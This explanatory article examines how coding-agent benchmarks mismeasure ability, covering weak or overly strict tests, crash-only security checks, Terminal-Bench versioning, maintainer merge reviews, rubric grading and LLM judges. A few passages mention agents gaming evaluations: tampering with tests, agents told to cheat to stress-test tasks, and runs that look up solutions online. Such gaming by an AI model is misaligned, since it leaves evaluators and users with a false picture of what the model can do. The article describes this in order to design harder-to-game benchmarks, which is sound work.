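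*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found more errors with a system that writes tests for code the existing tests do not reach. The system then generates plausible but wrong patches that still pass, and adds tests to catch them. This strengthened the tests for half of the Verified tasks. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted patches from the top 30 agents, or 19.8%, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In a sample of 150 Pro tasks, the tests were weak about as often as in Verified, even though agents scored much lower on Pro.

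Some of these rejections are debatable. In one Django task, the patch has to give a database password to a program that accepts only text. The original test used only text passwords, so 25 patches passed without converting other types. The strengthened test uses a number as the password, and those patches fail. The gold patch converts the password to text, but a developer reading the issue might reasonably assume that passwords are already text.

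The percentages from 2024 and 2025 describe agents that developers have since replaced, so subtracting them from a score earned in late 2026 would be misleading. The SWE-ABS figures are more recent, but they also predate the newest models. Until someone repairs the weak tests, new agents can pass them with incorrect code, just as the old ones did.

### When stopping the crash counts as a fix

Security benchmarks often use a narrower check than SWE-bench does. They test whether the patched program still crashes on a proof of concept, an input known to trigger the flaw. Le and colleagues at Northwestern University tested how much this check misses, using 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. For each bug, they ran the proof of concept and the project's existing tests, then the tests that the maintainers had added with the real fix. All three models ran in the same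 harness, OpenCode.

| Model | Crash stopped | Existing tests passed | Maintainers' new tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 101 cases, but 33 of those patches failed the maintainers' tests. The benchmark would look nearly solved if patches only had to stop the crash. Opus 4.7 was no longer a leading model when the study appeared in October 2026, so newer models may do better.

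For example, PHP's range() function, which produces a list of numbers or letters, had a bug that made PHP crash on certain mixed inputs because the function treated a value as text when it was not. The maintainers corrected the check that decides whether the inputs are text. A more defensive patch makes the function raise an error unless both inputs are text. This also stops the crash and passes PHP's older tests, but it rejects calls that PHP is meant to accept, such as range(9.9, '0'). Only the test the maintainers added catches this mistake.

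The gap of about 30 points between the two measures probably overstates how many fixes were bad. Maintainers' tests are the same kind of test that OpenAI's reviewers often found too strict, so some of the 33 patches may be acceptable alternatives. But other work also finds that patches can pass a narrow check and still be wrong. In *PatchBench* (2026), 83.1% of patches stopped the original crash, but agents solved only 45.3% of the tasks once the checks also covered the program's normal behaviour. Four agents stopped the crash at similar rates (96.2% to 98.1%), but their full scores ranged from 42.3% to 59.2%. Fuller tests can also miss incomplete fixes. In *SecProbe* (2026), a security expert judged 8 of 100 test-passing patches incomplete.

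Crash-only scores also depend on what the harness tells the agent. On the 25 C and C++ bugs, Le and colleagues found that instructions for building and testing the project raised Sonnet 4.0's rate of stopped crashes from 72% to 92%, but its pass rate on the maintainers' tests only from 28% to 36%. They also reviewed 13 patching benchmarks and datasets. Five of these target AI agents, and each of the five left at least one of nine known pitfalls unaddressed, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*.

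### Repairing the tests

Tests that are too strict can be loosened. Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 relax the tests of the flagged Verified tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. With the relaxed tests, 61% passed. If all the newly passing patches were correct, each of the top 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 tasks. The median gain would be 45 tasks, or nine percentage points.

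That is an upper limit, because a looser test also lets more wrong patches through. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the previously failed patches passed. Most of those patches came from five tasks. They inspected a few patches from each and found that in four of the five tasks, the patches missed a related case that the original test had rightly covered. When the model was allowed to leave tests unchanged, it did so on all 79 tasks. But it is also one of the two models that had judged the tests, so this result is not independent confirmation of those judgments.

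Stronger tests can also reject correct solutions. The SWE-ABS tests lowered the scores of the top agents by an average of 14.6 points, and some of that drop may come from new false rejections. *TestJack* (2026) reports that additional tests written for DeepSWE checked a point the prompt left open in 29 of the 113 tasks, even though people had written and reviewed the prompts. Most models that passed the official tests had skipped the unstated requirement. Adding such tests to the grader would penalize agents for ambiguity in the prompt.

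Benchmark builders can instead leave the test alone and add the missing requirement to the instruction, but this is hard to do without giving away the solution. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) attempted 588 such repairs on SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training agents. It accepted only the 184 that passed both a check for leaked answers and a second audit, and removed the rest from the collection.

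*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scale AI checked the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Language models looked for faults, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the results. Instructions had to state every behaviour that the hidden tests checked, but not how the gold patch achieved it. After an instruction was edited, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch wrote a solution from it. The edit stayed only if that solution passed the hidden tests. When a test was faulty, the team usually dropped the task and almost never rewrote the test.

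| Main fault | Tasks repaired | Tasks dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction never states | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instruction gives away test or solution details | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty grading setup or container | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The 480 affected tasks make up 66% of the original set, about twice OpenAI's estimate of broken tasks, but the two figures measure different things. In 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, often to run fewer tests so that an unrelated crash or timeout would not cause a good patch to fail. These faults may not have changed any agent's result.

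Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the repaired set, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solved 87.2%. Clearer instructions, fairer grading and the removal of bad tasks have left little room to rank the strongest models, so Dan and colleagues also report results on a harder subset of 51 tasks, where scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. Each task in that subset is worth almost two percentage points.

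### Auditing by machine, and publishing the results

Language models have made audits much cheaper. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a tool that gives a model a task's instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment, and asks it to find inconsistencies. On ScienceAgentBench, which has 102 scientific data-analysis tasks, BenchGuard found 12 faults that the benchmark's creators later confirmed. One instruction named a data file recorded at 1,000 readings a second, but the reference solution used a different file recorded at 100. Another asked for chemical formulas in a text notation, but the grading script checked for drug names. Several rounds of expert review had missed both faults.

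Five models together also found 20 of the 24 problems that experts had corrected in a 50-task biology benchmark, for less than $15. Tu and colleagues still leave the final decision to experts. The Pro repair shows the need for this, because the engineers who checked the 200 tasks flagged in the last round of audits rejected the complaints about 45 of them. An auditor can also flag a broken task for the wrong reason. Aggarwal and Hu cite a test of such tools in which counting every flagged task as a success overstated the share of defects found by up to 54 percentage points.

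Audits are more useful when auditors publish a verdict for each task. Aggarwal and Hu could measure the accuracy of their judges because OpenAI had released its 2024 reviewers' ratings task by task. They could regrade old patches without running any agents because the SWE-bench project publishes what each agent submitted. OpenAI's two 2026 posts give only percentages and a few examples, so the calculations above give only a minimum for how many broken tasks a model passed. With a full list of verdicts, anyone could score a model separately on the sound tasks.

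Labeling and repairing tasks also creates more versions of a benchmark. Pro's public tasks now exist in the original version, V2, and a separate revision called SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which rewrote 102 tasks and kept the other 629. A "SWE-Bench Pro" score means little without the version it was measured on.

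## Terminal work, whole programs and private codebases

Terminal-Bench has gone through six versions since May 2025, so a bare score on it is even harder to interpret than a bare SWE-Bench Pro score. Few of Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks start from a past GitHub fix, unlike those in the SWE-bench family.

### What a Terminal-Bench task contains

Each Terminal-Bench task has an instruction, a container, tests and an "oracle" solution that shows one valid approach, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). Typical tasks are compiling a program, training a model or configuring a system. In version 3.0, the finished work can be a database snapshot, a trained model, a mathematical proof, an engineering drawing or a music score, according to the Terminal-Bench team.

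The agent may use the internet. Its instructions include a time limit and a request not to search for solutions to the task. The team calls this request "surprisingly effective", although it later dropped two tasks because their solutions had become public. When the agent stops, the evaluation software copies its files into a separate container and runs the tests there. This blocks many ways of tampering with the tests and lets the team apply corrected tests to old work without running the agent again.

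Justin Bauer, a reviewer for the benchmark, describes the checks on new tasks in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026). The oracle solution must score 1, and an agent that does nothing must score 0. Reviewers read transcripts of strong agents attempting the task, and other agents are explicitly told to cheat. Bauer later found that a few of the hardest tasks in the finished set had passed every check, yet nobody could solve them as written. Some had tests that didn't match the instructions, and others had time limits too short for the work the oracle solution assumed. A task that every agent fails may therefore be broken, and the score alone cannot show whether it is.

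### Six versions and their scores

| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder, more carefully chosen tasks |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 28 tasks repaired |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New set of tasks in seven domains |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | Eight tasks removed, about 20 revised, eight hours for every task |
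| 4.1 | By November 2026 | 66 | Same tasks, updated tests |

The repairs in version 2.1 show how much faulty tasks can distort a comparison. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that nine tasks relied on outside software that had since changed, and eight gave some valid solutions too little time or computing power to finish reliably. Others had instructions that did not match the tests, including one that asked for a PostgreSQL database query while its tests expected the output of Spark SQL, a different system.

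Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* compares 14 pairings of model and harness before and after the repairs, and scores rose for 12 of them. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 58.0% to 70.1% in Claude Code, but only from 62.9% to 63.8% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference harness. With this model, Terminus 2 therefore scored higher than Claude Code before the repairs but lower afterwards.

Version 3.0 replaced the tasks because the strongest agents had bunched together near the top. Scores fell by 50 points or more, and they shifted again a month later in 4.0:

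| Model and harness | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 83.8% | 33.8% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 78.9% | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 78.4% | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 74.6% | 14.6% | 12.4% |

The last column comes from the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. Removing tasks cannot explain all of Fable 5's gain between 3.0 and 4.0. A score of 33.8% on 74 tasks is about 25 solved tasks. Even if Fable 5 had failed all eight removed tasks, dropping them would have raised its score to only 38%. The rest of the gain must come from the repaired tasks, the larger time and computing budgets, or differences between the runs. Sonnet 5 did not benefit. The Terminal-Bench team says the model still ran into time and output limits in 4.0, where it used more than three times as many tokens (the units of text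 a model reads and writes) as Claude Opus 5.

Since version 3.0, the benchmark's version number has indicated how to treat old results. The first digit changes when something the agent sees or uses has changed, and the team must then run every agent again. The second digit changes when only the grading has changed, so the team can regrade the saved work. Changes to the third digit don't affect scores. Harbor, the platform that hosts the benchmark, recommends that model developers cite the exact version with any score.

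Under this rule, moving from 4.0 to 4.1 requires only regrading. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* describes 4.1 as the same 66 tasks with updated verifiers (the benchmark's name for its tests). Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* explains that the company now uses 4.1 in its coding-agent index, alongside FrontierCode and the codebase questions from SWE-Atlas.

In late November 2026, Copilot Fusion led Snorkel AI's summary of 4.1 with 71.2%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, both at 65.8%. The summary doesn't list a harness for any of them, but on the 4.0 leaderboard Opus 5.5 had scored 64.8% in Claude Code. Google reports 57% on 4.1 for its cheaper Gemini 4 Hydrogen, according to TecAdmin (2026), a website for system administrators.

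A model's score on the same version can also differ by source. Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K3.1 Pro at 67.2% on 4.0, the highest score on its list, while Snorkel AI shows it at 60.9%. The gap is about four tasks, enough to change which model ranks first. Agents with equal scores can differ greatly in cost. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both scored 58.2% on 4.0 in Codex, but the full run cost about $600 with Sol and $3,300 with Astra.

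*TerminalWorld* (2026), a rival benchmark, argues that tasks in terminal benchmarks often differ from what developers really do, so a high score may not show how well an agent handles routine terminal work. The Terminal-Bench team partly addressed this when it called for 3.0 tasks that "a human would be paid to do". But it also asked for tasks well beyond what current models could manage, and it removes a task once all the latest models solve it every time. Both rules keep the benchmark useful for ranking strong agents but exclude ordinary jobs, so a score of 65% probably understates how often an agent would succeed at everyday terminal work.

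### Rebuilding a program without its source code

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can recreate an entire program. It uses 200 open-source programs, ranging from small command-line utilities to the SQLite database, the PHP interpreter and the video tool FFmpeg. The agent receives the user documentation and the compiled program, which it can run but not read. It must reproduce the program's behaviour by writing new source code, in any programming language, and a build script. It has no internet access and must finish within 1,000 steps and six hours.

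The agent has to find out what the program does by trying it. Yang and colleagues compare this to a developer asking a product manager what should happen when a user types a particular option. In their experiments, four representative models used 23% to 34% of their actions to run or inspect the original program.

A separate agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the tests. Unlike the agents being evaluated, it could read the source code. It ran the original program on many inputs and recorded the outputs, then kept adding tests for code that the earlier ones missed. Yang and colleagues discarded any test that the original program did not pass reliably or that a dummy program could pass. The typical task has 770 tests, and the largest has 14,645.

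This design avoids the overly strict tests of SWE-bench Verified, because ProgramBench tests check only outward behaviour. An agent can see the expected output by running the same command on the original program, and Yang and colleagues found no test that used an undocumented option. However, the generated tests cover some programs poorly. Across 100 projects, they ran a median of 86% of the original code, but only 47% for FFmpeg and 13% for Doxygen, a documentation generator. They also don't measure speed or memory use, so a copy that runs a hundred times slower can still pass.

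In May 2026, Yang and colleagues reported results for nine models in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple harness. No model reproduced any program well enough to pass all its tests. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on six programs (3% of the tasks). Developers have since released several stronger models, so these results apply to the models of spring 2026.

The agents chose to submit, rather than being stopped by a limit, in 98.1% of the 1,800 runs, and only one run reached 1,000 steps. GPT-5.4 typically wrote nearly all its code in one go and submitted after 17 commands. Because the tests are hidden, an agent must decide for itself when its copy is complete, and these agents usually decided too early. A harness that made them keep comparing their copy with the original might have raised the scores. Yang and colleagues did not test such a harness, though they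 suggest trying several agents together.

### Partial credit and finished work

The gap between 0% and 3% depends on how the benchmark treats an almost complete program. The stricter figure follows SWE-bench's all-or-nothing rule, while partial credit is the share of tests passed. But a typical ProgramBench task has 770 tests, compared with about 50 for SWE-bench, and a large test suite can turn a very small error rate into a failed task. If a rebuilt program had a 99.9% chance of passing each test, and the tests were independent, its chance of passing all 770 would be 0.999 to the power of 770, or about 46%. The true chance would be different because real failures tend to cluster, with one missing feature breaking many tests at once.

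Partial credit records progress that all-or-nothing scoring misses, but the percentage is hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues warn that it is useful only for comparing models, since even one failed test can point to a fundamental flaw. A program that passes 95% of 770 tests fails about 38, and those could involve a rarely used option or the program's main function.

Easy tests also inflate partial credit. Before Yang and colleagues added a check for weak tests, a program that did nothing useful passed 18.5% of the tests on average. The check cut this to 3.7%, and the team then deleted the remaining tests that such a program could pass. Duplicate tests cause a similar problem, because an agent earns credit several times for the same behaviour.

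Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* aims to make partial credit more meaningful. Vetto audited the original tasks, found several kinds of fault and built a set of 50 tasks with a new procedure. Five frontier models write tests in up to 15 separate attempts per program, and Vetto then removes redundant tests. Other agents look for leaks of the source code and try to exploit the scoring, and people make the final decisions. Vetto still uses the original harness settings and reports full resolution, near-complete solutions and average credit separately. The smaller set makes the resolution rate coarser, because each task now counts for two percentage points.

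FrontierSWE gives agents more time and scores every run on a scale from 0 to 100%. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes the September 2026 version, which has 34 tasks, with five runs per task and up to 20 hours per run. In one task, the agent has to rewrite the version-control program git in the programming language Zig. In others, it has to decode speech from recordings of brain activity or train a weather-forecasting model.

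According to TecAdmin, Anthropic's November 2026 results for its own models put Claude Fable 5.2 at 69.9% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 62.3% on FrontierSWE v2. Unfinished work can earn partial credit, so a score of 69.9% does not necessarily mean that Fable 5.2 finished about 24 of the 34 tasks. Partial credit makes more sense for open-ended tasks such as weather forecasting than for copying an existing program, because a better forecast is useful even if it is not the best possible one.

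### Requests from users and paid work

Some benchmarks change how the task is described rather than its size. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) phrases its 80 coding tasks as user requests instead of bug reports that already contain a diagnosis. The agent receives a full project and must find the relevant code in several modules and pass hidden tests. Only 10 of the tasks are bug fixes.

*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* is only partly realistic: 34 tasks come from real changes to open-source projects, 24 require the agent to reimplement existing software, and 22 are set in invented projects. A model is less likely to have seen the answers to tasks in the invented projects, but the changes they require don't come from a real need.

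SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI published in 2025, used jobs that clients had paid for on the freelance site Upwork. A model's score is the total price of the jobs it completes. The price is evidence that somebody wanted the work done. But one $10,000 job counts as much as a hundred $100 jobs, so a model could get a high score from a few expensive jobs while failing most of the others.

### Private code

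Companies also want to know whether an agent can work on code that no model has seen in training. Two benchmarks from 2026 had seemingly opposite results. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports a best result of 38.8% on ten tasks from several companies' private code. Snowflake, a cloud data company, reports that the best agent on SnowPR solved 62 of 65 tasks from its own code.

| | Real-SWE | SnowPR |
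|---|---|---|
| Code | Products of several companies, licensed by Specific Labs | Snowflake's main codebase (62 tasks) and a smaller one (3) |
| Instruction | Short request; the agent finds the details in the code and tools | Description of the change, including names the tests depend on |
| Attempts per task | 8 | 3 |
| Best result | 38.8% of attempts | 62 of 65 tasks solved at least once |
| Model and harness | Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 in an internal mode of Cortex Code |

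In one Real-SWE task, a billing service is sending every invoice without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service, and some charge no tax. Exempt customers pay no tax under any of these settings. The agent's code must also report addresses that the tax service rejects, without blocking the invoice, and file each sale once the customer has paid. The instruction gives these rules in one dense paragraph, and the agent must work out from the existing code how to implement them. The agent works with simulated copies of the tax service and the company's ledger.

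SnowPR's tasks are changes that Snowflake's engineers had already made and reviewed. Its main codebase contains 17 million lines of code, excluding tests, and the average reference fix changes 262 lines in four files. The grading follows SWE-bench.

The most obvious difference between the two results is what they count. Real-SWE reports the average share of successful attempts, whereas 62 of 65 is a pass@3 figure. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in three independent attempts is

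$$1-(1-p)^3$$

With p at 38.8%, this gives 77%. That is the highest pass@3 to expect from Real-SWE's best agent, because pass@3 is lower when some tasks are much easier than others. SnowPR's 62 of 65 is 95%, so the different measures explain a good part of the gap but not all of it. Snowflake's single-attempt success rates are also above 38.8%, at 80% on tasks that involved only Java and 55% on tasks that involved both Java and C++.

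Differences in the instructions probably explain much of the rest. Snowflake checks that each description names every new class or method that the hidden tests call. Specific Labs requires only that an agent can reasonably discover what the tests check, and calls its prompts "slightly underspecified". On SWE-Bench Pro, adding such details tripled GPT-5's score. Agents on SnowPR could also read the guidance that Snowflake keeps in its codebase for coding agents.

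Snowflake also filtered out many kinds of change before anyone wrote a task. In its largest search, simple rules cut 13,965 changes to 4,218, and a language model then ranked them by difficulty and by how well tests could grade them. Other agents examined 384 of the best candidates and accepted 84, and people reviewed the tasks built from these. The filters reject changes that depend on services a test container cannot start, whereas the billing task on Real-SWE depends on outside services. SnowPR therefore measures performance on work from one company's code that is easy to specify and test. Real-SWE includes messier work, but ten tasks are too few to estimate how often agents generally fail at it.

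Snowflake and Specific Labs also have commercial interests in their benchmarks' results. Snowflake offers customers its own coding agent, Cortex Code, and uses SnowPR to test and improve it. The agent that solved 62 tasks ran in a Cortex Code mode that customers could not yet use. If Snowflake tuned that mode on these tasks, the result overstates the agent's ability. But Snowflake also reports that Claude Code and Cursor passed about the same share of attempts with the same model, and that its own mode's main advantage was cost. Specific Labs presents Real-SWE as evidence that private company code is difficult for frontier models, so a low score supports its case for the benchmark. Outsiders cannot rerun either benchmark in full because the code is private.

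## Whether passing code is good enough to use

Snowflake's engineers had reviewed every reference change in SnowPR, but the agents' patches only had to pass tests. In a code review, another developer reads a proposed change before the project accepts it. Reviewers look for faults that tests rarely catch, such as code that is hard to read, lacks its own tests or documentation, ignores the project's conventions, or makes later changes harder.

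*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from the C++ project jsonschema in which the agent had to write a function called LOG_WARNING and send every warning in the program through it. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the others directly to standard error, the channel programs use for reporting problems. Users see the same text either way, so a test that compares the output cannot find the fault. But if a developer later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go there. The task's grading criteria treat this as a reason to reject the patch.

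Stronger tests would not help here, as they do with false passes, because the program already does what the user asked.

### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that passed

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared test results with full reviews. METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 issues from two large open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The issues had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a simple harness, passed the original developers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's researchers then examined 15 of the model's patches, including four that had passed the tests, and judged none of the 15 ready to merge.

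All four passing patches lacked adequate tests for the new code. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing errors, two had other quality problems, and one did not implement the core of the task correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to bring each patch up to standard, about a third of the time the original work took.

Four patches are too few to estimate a general rate, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) improves on both points. METR recruited four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches for 95 tasks. Of these, 265 had passed SWE-bench's tests. Five models wrote them, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they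 normally would, without knowing who had written each patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason. METR told them to overlook missing tests because the agents had not been properly prompted to write any.

Because reviewers often disagree, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written gold patches as a control, without saying that these were the originals the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% merge rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

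After this adjustment, about half of the patches that had passed the tests would still not have been merged. Test scores averaged 24 percentage points higher than the adjusted merge rates and 35 points higher than the unadjusted ones. METR also converted test scores and merge rates into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes based on test results and 8 minutes based on maintainers' decisions, although the short tasks in Verified make both figures rough.

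Maintainers rejected patches for different reasons depending on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that failed to fix the issue. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the gain was in code quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Anthropic models on quality, which comparing test scores would not have revealed.

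### Objections to METR's comparison

The agents had one attempt and never saw the reviewers' comments. A human contributor usually gets comments, revises the patch and resubmits it. The gold patches are the result of that process, so METR was comparing first drafts with final versions. METR acknowledges this and does not claim that the models couldn't pass review. It expects better prompting to fix many of the quality problems. The study shows how far a test score can overstate what an agent delivers unaided, but it provides much less evidence about what a developer and an agent can produce together.

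The control is also small, at 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. A model with a 34% merge rate would then have an adjusted score between 42% and 62%. METR's published error margins don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old patches and judged them more leniently, which would make the agents look worse than they were.

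METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. But METR did not pick those patches at random, and the later audits of Verified found overly strict tests in many more tasks. If those audits are right, the agents' merge rates should be somewhat higher and the gap smaller.

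METR's evidence that the gap between test scores and merge rates is growing is weak. Merge rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but most of that difference disappears when the comparison includes only the leading model from each period. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old, so the 24-point gap is not a reliable estimate for scores from late 2026.

### FrontierCode: writing the review down

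Asking maintainers to review every patch from every new model would be slow and expensive. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has maintainers write down their standards once so software can apply them repeatedly. For the first version of its FrontierCode benchmark, released in June 2026, more than 20 developers built tasks from 36 open-source projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The task instructions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. They come with the project's general rules on testing and style, and the agent has to infer the rest, as a human contributor would.

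The criteria use several kinds of check:

| What the grader checks | How |
|---|---|
| The requested behaviour | Hidden tests. On open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts the tests or the code so that names and wording match the agent's choices |
| Existing behaviour and formatting | Commands for building the project and checking its style must finish without errors |
| The agent's own tests | They must fail on the old code, which shows that they detect the problem |
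| Scope | Limits on which files the patch may touch and how much it may change. Sometimes a model checks that the edit stays inside one function |
| Code quality | A language model reads the patch against a written criterion, and its score must reach a threshold |

Maintainers classify each criterion as a blocker, meaning they wouldn't merge a patch that failed it, or a non-blocker, such as a style preference. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets, so a patch that misses only non-blockers worth 30% of the weight scores 70%. Cognition also reports a pass rate, which counts every patch that meets all the blockers as a full success. The pass rate can never be lower than the average score, so people comparing models need to know which one is reported.

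Each author then tests their own rubric in three ways. They try to earn points with a deliberately wrong or lazy solution, check that a valid solution different from the reference passes, and score four solutions of different quality to see whether the scores spread out. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than SWE-Bench Pro, though they apply that figure only to false passes in one passage and to all errors in another. Outsiders cannot check the figure because Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination.

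Claude Opus 4.8 led the first version of FrontierCode with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version that also gives zero to runs flagged for looking up the solution online. Each model's score in this version is the average of five runs at its best-scoring reasoning setting. The models run in different harnesses.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder set of tasks on 27 October 2026. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and the tasks now include security patches and performance work. The criteria also place more weight on thoroughness.

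| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

These scores predate the November models. Fewer than eight points separated the six models on version 1.1, but almost 22 separate them on version 2.0. The top two lost about ten points each, and the other four lost between 19 and 26. SWE-2 fell from third place to last. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon is modest on the older version and large on the newer one.

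### SWE-Atlas and the model as judge

Some of the work that developers give to agents, such as answering questions about a codebase, produces no code to test. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* includes 124 such questions about 11 projects in Go, Python, C and TypeScript. In one, a mail server called maddy has a low limit on retries and tries to deliver to an address that never responds. The agent must report the exact sequence of connection attempts, how long each one waits, and which log entries separate a retry from the final failure. The questions are designed so that reading the code is not enough, and the agent has to run the program and trace what happens.

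When Scale Labs released the questions, the top models passed about 30% of them at the strictest setting, which requires an answer to meet every criterion in its rubric.

A language model can apply such a rubric cheaply. For each criterion, the evaluation software sends the judge model the agent's work, the criterion and instructions for marking it. The judge returns a verdict or a score, and the software combines the results under fixed rules. The judge only has to check narrow points, such as whether an answer gives the timeout for the second attempt, rather than assess the answer's overall quality. Such rubrics also grade attempts to replicate research papers.

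To find out whether a judge is reliable, researchers have experts mark a sample of the same work without seeing the judge's verdicts, then compare the two. The share of verdicts that match can mislead. If experts consider 85% of criteria met, a judge that marks everything as met agrees with them 85% of the time and has learned nothing. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

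Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side marks a criterion as met. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the judge that always approves. If the judge and the experts each mark 85% of criteria as met and agree on 90% of all criteria, chance agreement is 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, and kappa is about 0.61.

Experts also disagree, which limits how closely any judge can match them. Maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had once merged. A judge that matched one maintainer perfectly would still often disagree with another, so a study of a judge needs at least two human graders to show how much agreement is achievable.

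Small error rates add up when an answer must meet every requirement, as they do across ProgramBench's hundreds of tests. Suppose a rubric has 12 compulsory criteria and the judge gets 3% of its verdicts wrong at random. A perfect answer then passes with probability 0.97^12, or about 69%, so the judge fails nearly a third of perfect answers. An answer that misses one criterion passes only about 2% of the time. Random mistakes by the judge therefore lower a strict score far more often than they raise it. Systematic mistakes can move the score either way, and a judge that is too lenient will raise every model's score.

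Even when the judge applies a rubric correctly, the rubric can produce false rejections and false passes, just as hidden tests can. Cognition looks for both, but its checks mainly show that better solutions score higher than worse ones. A rubric can rank solutions correctly and still set the passing threshold in the wrong place. The LOG_WARNING criterion, for example, is a blocker, so a patch that fails it scores zero even if it prints exactly the right text. Another maintainer might have merged the patch and fixed the line in a minute.

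When a model rewrites FrontierCode's tests to accept an agent's function names, it might also remove a requirement, as happened when Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the Verified tests. The quality judge reads the agent's changes, so it may miss that a new function duplicates one already in the project.

### SlopCodeBench: what happens when the agent has to live with its own code

Code that is hard to change causes trouble only when somebody changes it, so a benchmark that stops after one patch can't detect that trouble. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) makes the agent repeatedly extend its own program. It has 36 problems, written by hand and divided into 196 stages. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for text patterns. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic corrections, and finally Go, Rust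 and Java. An agent that wrote Python-specific rules throughout its first version has much more to rewrite than one that kept the language-specific parts separate.

The instructions describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent makes all the design decisions. At each stage it receives its earlier code and the new requirements, but not its earlier conversation. All the hidden tests from previous stages still apply, so an early mistake can make the agent fail every later stage.

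Orlanski and colleagues measure quality with formulas instead of a judge. Their measure of erosion shows how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function. Each "if" or loop adds one. The mass of a function $f$ is its complexity multiplied by the square root of its number of lines (SLOC), and erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

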